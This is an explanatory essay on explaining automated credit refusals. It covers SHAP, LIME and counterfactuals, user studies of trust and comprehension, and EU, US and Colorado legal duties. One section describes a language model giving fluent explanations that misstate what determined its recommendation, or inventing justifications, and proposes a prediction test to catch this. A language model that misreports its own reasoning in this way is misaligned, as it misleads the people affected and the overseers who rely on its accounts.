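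However, they didn't test any modern readable model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends two. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model with learned curves. Penalized logistic tree regression extracts short rules from small decision trees and gives each a weight in a linear formula, so it could find a rule like the one that takes 10 points from Ana. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for boosted trees and 0.8440 for a large pretrained network. That was a medical task based on survey answers, so the result may not hold for the loan applicants above.

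*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. It found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions and no reliable way to tell from a dataset which method would do best, so a lender has to try several. The standard readable methods have to meet is also rising, because neural networks now match or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables, according to *TabArena* (2025). Rudin's milder proposal suits this evidence well, because it would make each lender measure on its own data how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable method.

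Defenders of post-hoc methods can point to uses where a wrong hint does little harm. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations remain useful for exploring data and debugging code. A developer who sees an odd attribution can query the model, look at similar cases and drop the idea if these checks don't support it.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that large language models have already removed the choice between readable and unreadable models in many domains, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli proposes that an explicit probability model should do the reasoning while the language model handles the text, and does not defend post-hoc explanations. The objection to Rudin is strong for a task like reading letters from benefit claimants, but weaker for a credit score calculated from a table of figures.

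## What lay readers understand, and how explanations change their trust

An explanation can narrow down how the model behaves, but it helps Ana only if she reads it correctly. Some researchers test this by giving people a task, such as predicting the model's answer for a new case, and counting the mistakes. Others ask people whether they found the explanation clear, satisfying or fair. An explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

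### One refusal on four screens

Take the first baseline again, the applicant who earns €44,000 and scores 22. The bank could turn Ana's refusal into any of these displays:

| Display | What Ana sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | debt −17, time in job −11, income −8 | the baseline, the approval threshold, a change that would be enough |
| Ranked list | 1. debt payments, 2. time in job, 3. income | everything the chart lacks, plus the size of each contribution |
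| Counterfactual sentence | "We would have approved you with debt payments at 38 percent of income." | other routes to approval, the part played by her short time in the job |
| What-if form | boxes for the three figures, and the resulting score | any hint about which figure to change |

The bank could easily fill some of the gaps by printing the baseline applicant's figures under the chart and drawing a line at 0, so that Ana sees she lacks 14 points, not 36. The ranked list is harder to fix. Its order comes from the chart, so a different baseline can change it, and someone reading the list has no way to tell.

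Of the four, only the form can show Ana the 10-point deduction. If she lowers her debt percentage one point at a time, her score goes from −14 to −13, jumps to −2, and then rises to −1 and 0. The jump reveals the rule about 40 percent. If she sets her time in the job to two years and tries again, there is no jump, so she can also work out that the rule applies only to new employees. But this works only if the form shows the score. If it returned only "approved" or "refused", she would see three refusals and then an approval, and could not detect the jump.

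Few people would run such an experiment unprompted, and the form doesn't give reasons. It suits someone who already suspects a particular figure.

### Predicting what the model will do

A strict test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave LIME charts to 24 people and SHAP charts to 22. The charts explained a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. The researchers hid the names of the features because, in a trial run, people who saw a label like "crime rate" tended to rely on what they already believed about crime and house prices instead of reading the chart. The same could easily happen with loans. Anyone can guess that high debts count against an applicant, so a correct guess about the bank's model is weak evidence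 that the chart taught the reader something.

Each participant studied three homes with explanations of the model's answers, then predicted its answers for two new homes. They got 34 percent right with SHAP and 42 percent with LIME, while random guessing among the three classes would get a third right. The test was hard because the model had misjudged both new homes, so participants had to predict its mistakes. Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of counterfactual and misclassified homes, and the scores rose to 52 percent with SHAP and 65 percent with LIME. They credit the extra examples, but participants were answering the same questions about the same homes a second time, so practice probably explains some of the gain.

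All 46 people had experience in machine learning or data science, so they weren't lay readers either, though 34 had never used a tool like LIME. Applicants who have been refused are unlikely to do better.

Participants were poor judges of how well they were doing. In an earlier task about two other homes, 15 of the 20 people asked said the second home had been easier than the first, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly. The scale of the SHAP charts also misled people. The software stretches the bars to fill the plot, so they look long even when every contribution is tiny. An applicant with bars of −1.7, −1.1 and −0.8 would get a chart with the same shape as Ana's. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale, which takes no extra effort. A bank should certainly use one if it sends out charts at all.

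In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues compared explanations in an online experiment where 236 people estimated house prices with an AI model's help. One group got no explanation and another got a score for each feature. A third got ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each change, like the sentence in Ana's letter. The last group got interval counterfactuals, which give a range. For Ana, one might read: "With your income and time in the job, we would have approved any debt percentage from 0 to 38."

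In the first round, people saw the house, the AI's price and, in all but one group, an explanation, and then estimated the true price. Compared with the group that had no explanation, the error was lower by 0.164 with intervals, 0.123 with single values and 0.097 with feature scores, in the units of the fitted statistical model. Only the result for intervals was statistically significant, though p for single values was 0.079, a little above the usual limit of 0.05. In the second round, people no longer saw the AI's price or an explanation, and they guessed what the AI would predict. The four groups did not differ significantly in this round.

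Intervals did better than no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and 0.164 is not far from 0.123. Röber and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that their results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals. It's also debatable whether the first round measured understanding, because people could see the AI's price while they made their own estimate and could have reduced their error just by staying closer to it. Ana needs an idea of how the model would treat figures other than the ones in front of her. The second round came much closer to testing that, and none of the explanations helped.

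Earlier experiments found more benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. Choudhury and colleagues cite two, with more than 330 participants, in which counterfactuals helped people make more accurate predictions than causal explanations or no explanation did. The house-price study doesn't refute those results, since its tasks were different and its single-value group also showed a trend toward a benefit. But a bank can't assume that a counterfactual sentence will teach applicants how its model works, and it may not need to. Ana can act on "38 percent" without understanding anything else, as long as the sentence is true and she doesn't change her job in the meantime.

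### Liking an explanation and learning from it

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) covers software that predicts the outcome of a business process in progress. Counterfactuals improved people's performance on the task but did worse on satisfaction and simplicity. Rule-based explanations balanced those two better. No style of explanation significantly changed how confident people felt in their decisions.

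Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) rated several types of explanation for different decisions. They rated complete explanations highest on every quality, and counterfactuals second to last for being sufficient and understandable. For loan refusals, though, the counterfactual was among the most popular choices. This makes sense if people judge an explanation partly by whether they can use it. Stating what income would have been enough explains little about the credit model, but someone who still wants the loan would want to know it.

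Choudhury and colleagues cite a review in which only 21 percent of studies of counterfactual methods included a user test, and 7 percent used one to compare methods. The rest relied on formulas, such as the distance between the original case and the altered one. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these formulas with human ratings. The formulas measured, among other things, how many features change, how far they move, and how closely the altered case resembles real ones. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 people rating each one.

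The formulas matched the ratings only weakly, and the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. Combining several formulas didn't reliably improve the match and often worsened it. So when a paper reports that a new method produces closer or sparser counterfactuals, a bank learns little about what its customers will think of them.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, this study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. The average ratings also hardly varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, they were typically within about 0.2 of 2.1, which left the formulas few differences to predict.

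Participants rated the explanations separately for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, but a single underlying score accounted for 74 percent of the variation across all five ratings. People seem to have formed one general impression and applied it to every question. Their answers to "Is the provided explanation understandable?" therefore mostly reflect whether they liked the explanation, not what they understood.

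### Which advice people would take

A counterfactual is also advice, and people may sensibly prefer one piece of advice to another without understanding the model. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study, 20 crowd workers each looked at 20 rejected loan applications, with two possible changes for each, and picked the change they found more acceptable. The nearest counterfactual matched their choice in 63.81 percent of cases, while picking at random would have matched half.

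The pairs weren't typical either. The researchers picked cases where plain distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other. The weights were their own guesses about how hard it is for applicants to change each feature. People chose the option with the lower weighted distance only 36 percent of the time, so those guesses predicted their choices worse than chance. The pilot therefore compares plain distance with only one alternative and doesn't show how often people generally accept the nearest counterfactual.

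The workers' comments help to explain why the weights failed. One worker ranked improving their credit score as the second easiest of the five changes, after changing the size of the loan, while another ranked it as the hardest, so no fixed set of weights can suit both.

Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study of credit applications with 41 participants. They used each person's choices to estimate how hard that person found each change, and proposed a two-stage model of how people choose. A person first rejects any option that changes a feature by more than they find acceptable, then picks the option with the smallest distance, weighting each change by how hard they find it. The model predicted 84 percent of choices.

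However, these people were choosing between changes that they would never have to make. The pilot paid its workers $3. They only had to tick a box to say they would rather earn more than borrow less, whereas Ana would have to find the money. She might also choose more carefully, because she knows things about her own job and family that a survey participant has to imagine. The experiments so far show that a bank shouldn't choose Ana's advice by formula alone, but they don't show what she would choose.

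### Reasons that make a refusal feel fair

Explanations also affect what people think of the decision and of whoever made it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this on 4,250 people in Germany, using letters in which public authorities turned down requests. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother wanted a place in a bilingual daycare, and a student wanted to join a master's programme. The letters carried either a human signature or a notice that the decision was fully automated. Each participant read all three cases, with the same type of reasons given in each, and rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

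Compared with a letter that gave no reasons, the ratings rose by these amounts:

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| a statement that the authority followed "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| the general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| the criteria and a counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| the criteria and the direct cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the person's own case raised fairness ratings the most, especially for automated decisions. Without any reasons, people rated automated decisions more than half a point less fair than human ones, but these reasons reduced the gap to about 0.2 points.

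Counterfactuals and direct causes did about equally well across the three cases, except in the daycare letters. One version told the mother there was no free place in the daycares she had chosen. The counterfactual version told her she could have had an offer if she had considered daycares further from home. People rated the counterfactual as less fair, perhaps because it sounds as if the refusal was the mother's fault. A bank that tells Ana "you would have been approved if you earned €50,000" may seem unfair for the same reason.

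The sentence about "applicable regulations" in the top row of the table gives the reader no information, since every public authority is supposed to follow them. Yet when a human had made the decision, that sentence alone achieved nearly half the effect of the best explanation. In the university case, people even rated a human decision letter with this sentence as fairer than one with the actual admission criteria, and about as fair as those with individual reasons.

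No algorithm had decided any of these cases. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves so that they could compare human and automated decisions explained in the same words. This design was sensible for measuring perceptions, but the reasons raised the ratings even though readers could not check whether they were true. An authority could get the same improvement by giving reasons unrelated to how it decided.

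In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that affected people should be given the rationale for the system, which post-hoc explanations usually leave out. For Ana, this would be the bank's reasons for deducting 10 points from new employees with high debts. They argue that people need this rationale to judge whether the system is legitimate and where to direct a complaint. The German experiment supports them indirectly. If people respond even to the appearance of a justification, they evidently want one, and a real one would at least give them something to dispute.

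### When trust discourages an appeal

The effect extends beyond opinions to what people intend to do. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The study is probably *Explanation matters*, which Trinity lists among law professor Brian Barry's 2025 conference papers. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation.

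On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation.

A general account of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the outcome. The general account contains nothing about the reader's own case, so it can't help anyone judge whether the court decided that case correctly. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from getting an explanation at all. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, since the strongest link between explanations and trust was a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

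Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations help people feel that the court takes their perspectives seriously. Sometimes that benefits them, because an appeal takes time and money, and someone with no case is better off dropping it. If Ana's file is correct, an explanation that persuades her of this spares her a pointless complaint, and she can start paying off her debts instead.

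But if the bank has recorded her time in the job wrongly, the same reassurance costs her the loan. An invented example shows why the average can't tell these situations apart. Say the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake:

| What the bank sends | Complaints from the 50 wrongly refused | Complaints from the other 950 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation (40 percent of each group complain) | 20 | 380 | 400 |
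| a reassuring explanation (30 percent of each) | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| an explanation that exposes errors (60 percent and 20 percent) | 30 | 190 | 220 |

Both explanations reduce the number of complaints, so the bank might be pleased with either. But with the reassuring one, five more wrongly refused applicants never object, while with the other, ten more of them do. To find out which kind of explanation it is sending, the bank would have to compare applicants who were rightly refused with those who were wrongly refused. The groups in the Irish study differed only in the explanation they received, so its results fit either row.

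Explanations can also make people less accepting of a decision. In the study of process predictions, scores for each feature made participants somewhat less likely to agree with the software (an effect size of about 0.3, small to medium), although this effect was not significant in the high-accuracy group. An explanation can give readers grounds for doubt when it contains something they can recognise as wrong. Ana can check how long the explanation says she has been in her job, but not whether −11 is the right number of points for it. Freiesleben and colleagues consider counterfactuals and LIME of limited value for contesting a decision, and if they are right, such explanations may often reassure people more than they help them.

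Human involvement can reassure people in the same way. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. It disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. A bank could probably gain Ana's trust by telling her that a loan officer had looked at her file, even if the officer had only glanced at it.

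All of these participants judged a decision about someone else or an imagined one about themselves. People who have actually lost a case may react differently, because they know the facts and have a reason to look for mistakes. They may also be too angry or too tired to read the explanation. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI assistance had affected people when it was used in their own cases in the UK justice system. The fall in the intention to appeal is therefore a reason to measure real appeals, but it is too early for a court or a bank to rely on it.

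### Explanations written by language models

A bank could also have a language model write Ana's letter. The model may only put another program's results into words, or it may have made the decision itself and then be asked to explain it.

In the simpler arrangement, the bank passes the SHAP scores to the language model and asks for a friendly paragraph. The result might be: "Your debt payments were the main reason for our decision. They make up 42 percent of your income, and people who have recently started a job are more likely to fall behind." The 42 percent is in Ana's file, and software can check it. Debt payments are the "main reason" only in comparison with one baseline applicant, which the paragraph doesn't mention. The claim about people in new jobs isn't in the chart. It is the kind of justification that Kolarova and Schmude want banks to provide, but nobody at the bank provided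 this one. It may be true, or the model may have added it only because such letters usually say something similar. Even an empty sentence about regulations raised fairness ratings in Germany, so a fluent and specific one could be very persuasive.

A bank can limit this by allowing only figures and reasons from an approved list. The letters will then read more like forms, which may be acceptable.

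The harder case is a language model that reads an application and recommends refusing it. The model's explanation is another of its outputs, and it can read well without describing what determined the recommendation. The test that Jalali and colleagues used for charts works here too. Researchers can show people the explanation, ask them to predict what the model would decide about altered applications, and compare those predictions with the model's actual decisions.

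Suppose a language model followed the bank's formula exactly and explained Ana's refusal with "debt payments above 40 percent are too high". This explanation sounds reasonable and fits Ana's case. However, someone who believed it would wrongly expect the model to also refuse the applicant with Ana's income and debts but ten years in the job.

The comparison also needs a group of people who see only the decision. Readers can predict a lot from common sense, such as that a higher income helps, and the account should get credit only for what it adds. This is a bigger problem with a language model than with a chart, because the language model's explanations are likely to repeat what a sensible reader would have guessed. A bank can run a first version of the test without participants by listing what the account implies for a few hundred altered applications, running them through the decision model,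 and counting how often the account was right. An account that fails this check shouldn't go into Ana's letter, even if people like reading it.

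## What the law requires, and who must receive it

The bank's letter to Ana must meet legal requirements, even if people would prefer a different letter. In the European Union, three laws give refused applicants some right to an explanation, and in the United States lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Colorado is about to add its own law. The EU and US federal rules don't prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other method, so a bank has to work out whether its software's output satisfies them.

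| Rule | What the affected person gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision | on request, normally within a month |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | an explanation of the credit assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | on request, since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | on request, if no other EU law gives the same right |
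| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | the principal reasons for the refusal | within 30 days of a completed application, or on request after the refusal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | the role of the automated system, plus rights to data, correction and human review | within 30 days of the decision, from 1 January 2027 |

### When a refusal counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human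 to step in. Under Article 15(1)(h), an applicant who asks must also receive information about the logic of the decision, its significance and its expected consequences.

The word "solely" leaves two gaps. A bank can have an employee sign each refusal and say that a human decided. And if a lender buys its scores from a credit bureau, each company can say the other is responsible, because the bureau only supplied a number and the lender doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

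The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, addressed the second gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore owes the applicant an explanation of the score.

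Ana's bank calculates its own score. If its loan officers look at every file but follow the score almost every time, the same reasoning suggests that the score is the real decision. But the SCHUFA judgment concerned a score from a separate company, so the bank could argue that the judgment doesn't cover a score its own staff review.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

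An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The company gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had what she was owed. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court listed what she would need: her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information EU law requires the company to provide.

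On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't refuse on the grounds that its system is complicated. Sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore not meet it either if the company handed it over without explanation.

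Ana's bank could probably still meet the duty by printing its one-line formula with a sentence or two of explanation, but a bank whose model uses hundreds of decision trees couldn't meet it by sending her the trees.

### Would a counterfactual or a SHAP chart be enough?

The CJEU added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could accept an explanation that shows how different data about her would have changed the outcome. Counterfactuals give this information, and Wachter and colleagues had proposed them in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. But the CJEU left the decision to the national court and presented this kind of explanation as one acceptable form among others.

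A letter containing only the sentence "We would have approved you with debt payments at 38 percent of income" would probably not meet the legal requirement. The CJEU also requires that the person can understand which of her data the company used, and that sentence leaves out Ana's income and her time in the job. Three sentences, one for each feature, would cover all the data and show how much each figure had to change. A what-if form that displays the score would do this too.

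A SHAP chart, by contrast, names all three features but doesn't show which changes would have led to an approval. The −17 for debt also isn't a principle that the bank applied to Ana, since the number becomes −9 with a different baseline. The bank would have to add the baseline, the approval threshold and a sentence about the deduction, and this added text would explain more of the decision than the chart. A LIME explanation would be even harder to defend, because a fit as loose as those in Patel's experiment is a poor basis for stating the principles "actually applied".

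If Ana suspects that the bank has recorded her time in the job wrongly, she needs a copy of her data rather than an explanation from either method. The CJEU points out that checking the data is a separate matter, covered by the general right of access in Article 15. Ana can request the copy under that right, and the bank has to provide it even if a human made the decision.

### When the company claims a trade secret

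Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further details. Austrian law supported the company, because it generally excluded access where disclosure would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

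Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions, since it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The complaint about the burden is hard to rebut. CK's dispute was about a €10 phone contract, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after the 2019 decision in her favour. The complaint about technical information is true of what an applicant can insist on, although the judgment allows a court to order full or partial disclosure of protected information.

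*Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the CJEU left open what counts as "meaningful". It proposes borrowing criteria from computer science and from US standards agencies. Until courts adopt such criteria, a bank can identify inadequate explanations more confidently than adequate ones.

### The new rule for consumer credit

Ana has a stronger right under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. If Ana asks, the bank must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the decision.

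The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, such as Italy's *Decreto legislativo 31 dicembre 2025, n. 212* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026). As of early December 2026, the new rules have applied for only about two weeks, so courts have had no time to interpret them.

Górski finds the content of the right "anything but clear". The words "logic" and "significance" also appear in the GDPR, so decisions on the GDPR are the natural guide, but they conflict. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wanted companies to disclose both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for the individual result. An appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the general weights.

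Ana would learn from general weights only that debt payments count against applicants and time in the job counts in their favour, which she could have guessed. The directive requires an explanation of "the assessment of creditworthiness", which most naturally means the assessment of this applicant, and the Amsterdam ruling predates *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A bank that disclosed only general weights would be taking a considerable legal risk.

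A counterfactual fits the words "effects on the decision" well. But neither it nor a SHAP chart covers the risks of the automated processing, such as that a typing error in one field can get an applicant rejected, or that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories, so someone at the bank has to write that part. The bank should also prepare its loan officers, because applicants can ask for a review after receiving the explanation, and the reviewer will need to know more than the letter contains.

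### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

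Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers the same ground. Article 86 matters more to someone refused a job or a public benefit, because hiring systems and systems that assess eligibility for benefits are also on the list, and the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. A ranked list of SHAP scores could help an employer identify the main elements of a rejection, but it wouldn't show the system's role in the decision, such as whether a recruiter ever saw the application.

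An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the *National Law Review* reported that month. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays the right in Article 86. The postponed duties are in the Act's third chapter, whereas Article 86 is in the ninth, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 draft of the amendment postponed sections of the third chapter and left Article 86 unchanged. On that wording, the right already applies. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so an employer could argue that rejected applicants cannot invoke the right until December 2027.

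According to *The Right to Explanation* (2025), Article 86 will still have structural weaknesses once it applies, particularly in how people can enforce it and whom they can hold accountable.

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would clarify that a lender may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Another would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. If the European Parliament and the member states adopt these changes, Ana would keep her right to an explanation. But if she wanted the information mainly to prepare a lawsuit over the loan, a bank might try to call her request abusive, and whether it succeeded could depend on the wording of the second change.

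### Knowing whom to ask

To use any of these rights, the applicant must address the correct organisation, and a recent Italian case shows that this can be difficult. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for a loan that Poste offers at its post offices but Deutsche Bank provides. The bank refused. According to her complaint, it entered her existing financial commitments and net income in a shared platform, where colleagues handling loan files could see them. She also stated in the complaint that the application form had no field for her salary, because Poste supplied that figure to the bank itself (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*).

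On 7 October 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000. The companies' contracts described each as processing data on the other's behalf. The Garante found that both used the data for their own purposes, so each should have told applicants that the other received it. The Garante also rejected Poste's defence that its notice was short because of "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading long notices.

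Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) explains how this affected the applicant. By the bank's own account, she received only the final outcome, through Poste, while the credit analysis stayed between the two companies. A notice naming only Poste would have sent her to the wrong company for the reasons, since Poste hadn't made the decision. The Garante made no finding on whether the refusal was automated or whether the reasons were adequate, so the case isn't a precedent on explanations. But it shows that a bank could produce an excellent counterfactual that never reaches the applicant because she doesn't know the bank has it.

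### American reasons for refusal

If Ana lived in the United States, she wouldn't have to ask whether the decision was automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells her that she can request them within 60 days. If she requests them, the lender has another 30 days to reply.

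The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly says it is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of employment" without adding "too short".

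A counterfactual alone doesn't fit this format. "You would have been approved with an income of €50,000" describes a change that would have been enough for approval, but income may not have been a principal reason for the refusal. Income had the shortest bar in Ana's first SHAP chart. A ranked list from SHAP is much closer to what the rule requires, and the lender can leave out the numbers.

But SHAP needs a baseline, and the commentary accepts two methods for point-based scores that amount to two different baselines. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Suppose the typical applicant to Ana's bank is the first baseline from before, and the typical applicant who just passes earns €40,000,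 spends 44 percent of it on debts and has been in the job for three years, for a score of 2. The SHAP scores for Ana are then:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical applicant | −8 | −17 | −11 |
| a typical applicant who just passed | −4 | +2 | −14 |

The bank would list debt as the main reason under the first comparison but wouldn't list it at all under the second, because Ana's debts are lower than those of the person she is compared with. Yet she could get the loan by cutting her debt payments to 38 percent and changing nothing else. The commentary accepts both comparisons. It also forbids leaving out any principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the comparison, so this rule doesn't determine whether the bank must list debt.

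The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, published two circulars on complex models. In the first, from May 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. In the second, from September 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where they shop can't just write "purchasing history".

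Since then the bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025, and a lender would be unwise to build its procedures on either circular. But the circulars only interpreted duties that already existed. The statute, Regulation B and its commentary require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, whether they use a neural network or a points table. If the bureau abandons a circular, applicants mainly lose a clear signal that it will enforce the rule against lenders who rely on poor approximations.

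### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took full effect and businesses criticised for its risk-management duties. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* describes the change as a move from impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights.

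The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, even if a human is involved. Its definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that deny, end or materially reduce someone's access to something, and decisions about their eligibility, selection or compensation. Within 30 days of such a decision, the organisation must send the person a plain-language description of the technology's role. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the organisation must also describe the decision, offer a simple way to request more information about the technology and the data it used, and explain the rights to correct wrong data and to request meaningful human review.

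A bank might meet the first part of this duty by writing, "Our scoring system calculated that your application did not reach the required score, and a loan officer followed its recommendation." This describes the technology's role, but it would fail under Regulation B, where a missed score does not count as a reason. A SHAP list or a counterfactual would go beyond describing the role, and would fit better in the reply to a request for more information.

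How much further the bank must go depends partly on the state's attorney general. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these disclosures by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The attorney general also enforces the act under the state's consumer protection law. A rule requiring disclosure of the principal factors in each decision would bring Colorado close to the federal standard for credit and extend it to jobs and other areas that standard does not cover. If the rules required only a general description, rejected job applicants would learn little more than that software was involved.

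### What regulators can demand

A regulator is entitled to far more information than Ana is. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority can obtain access to all personal data and all information it needs for its work. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, which is one reason the CJEU could send disputed trade secrets to an authority or a court. A bank can show the authority the formula, its training data and other applicants' scores without showing them to a competitor.

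The AI Act works in a similar way. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation and instructions that help the organisations using a system to interpret its output. Górski sets these provisions aside because they govern the relationship between providers and these organisations and do not directly help the consumer. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can in some circumstances demand the source code. In the United States, lenders must keep consumers' applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months so that examiners can compare the reasons in the letters with the files.

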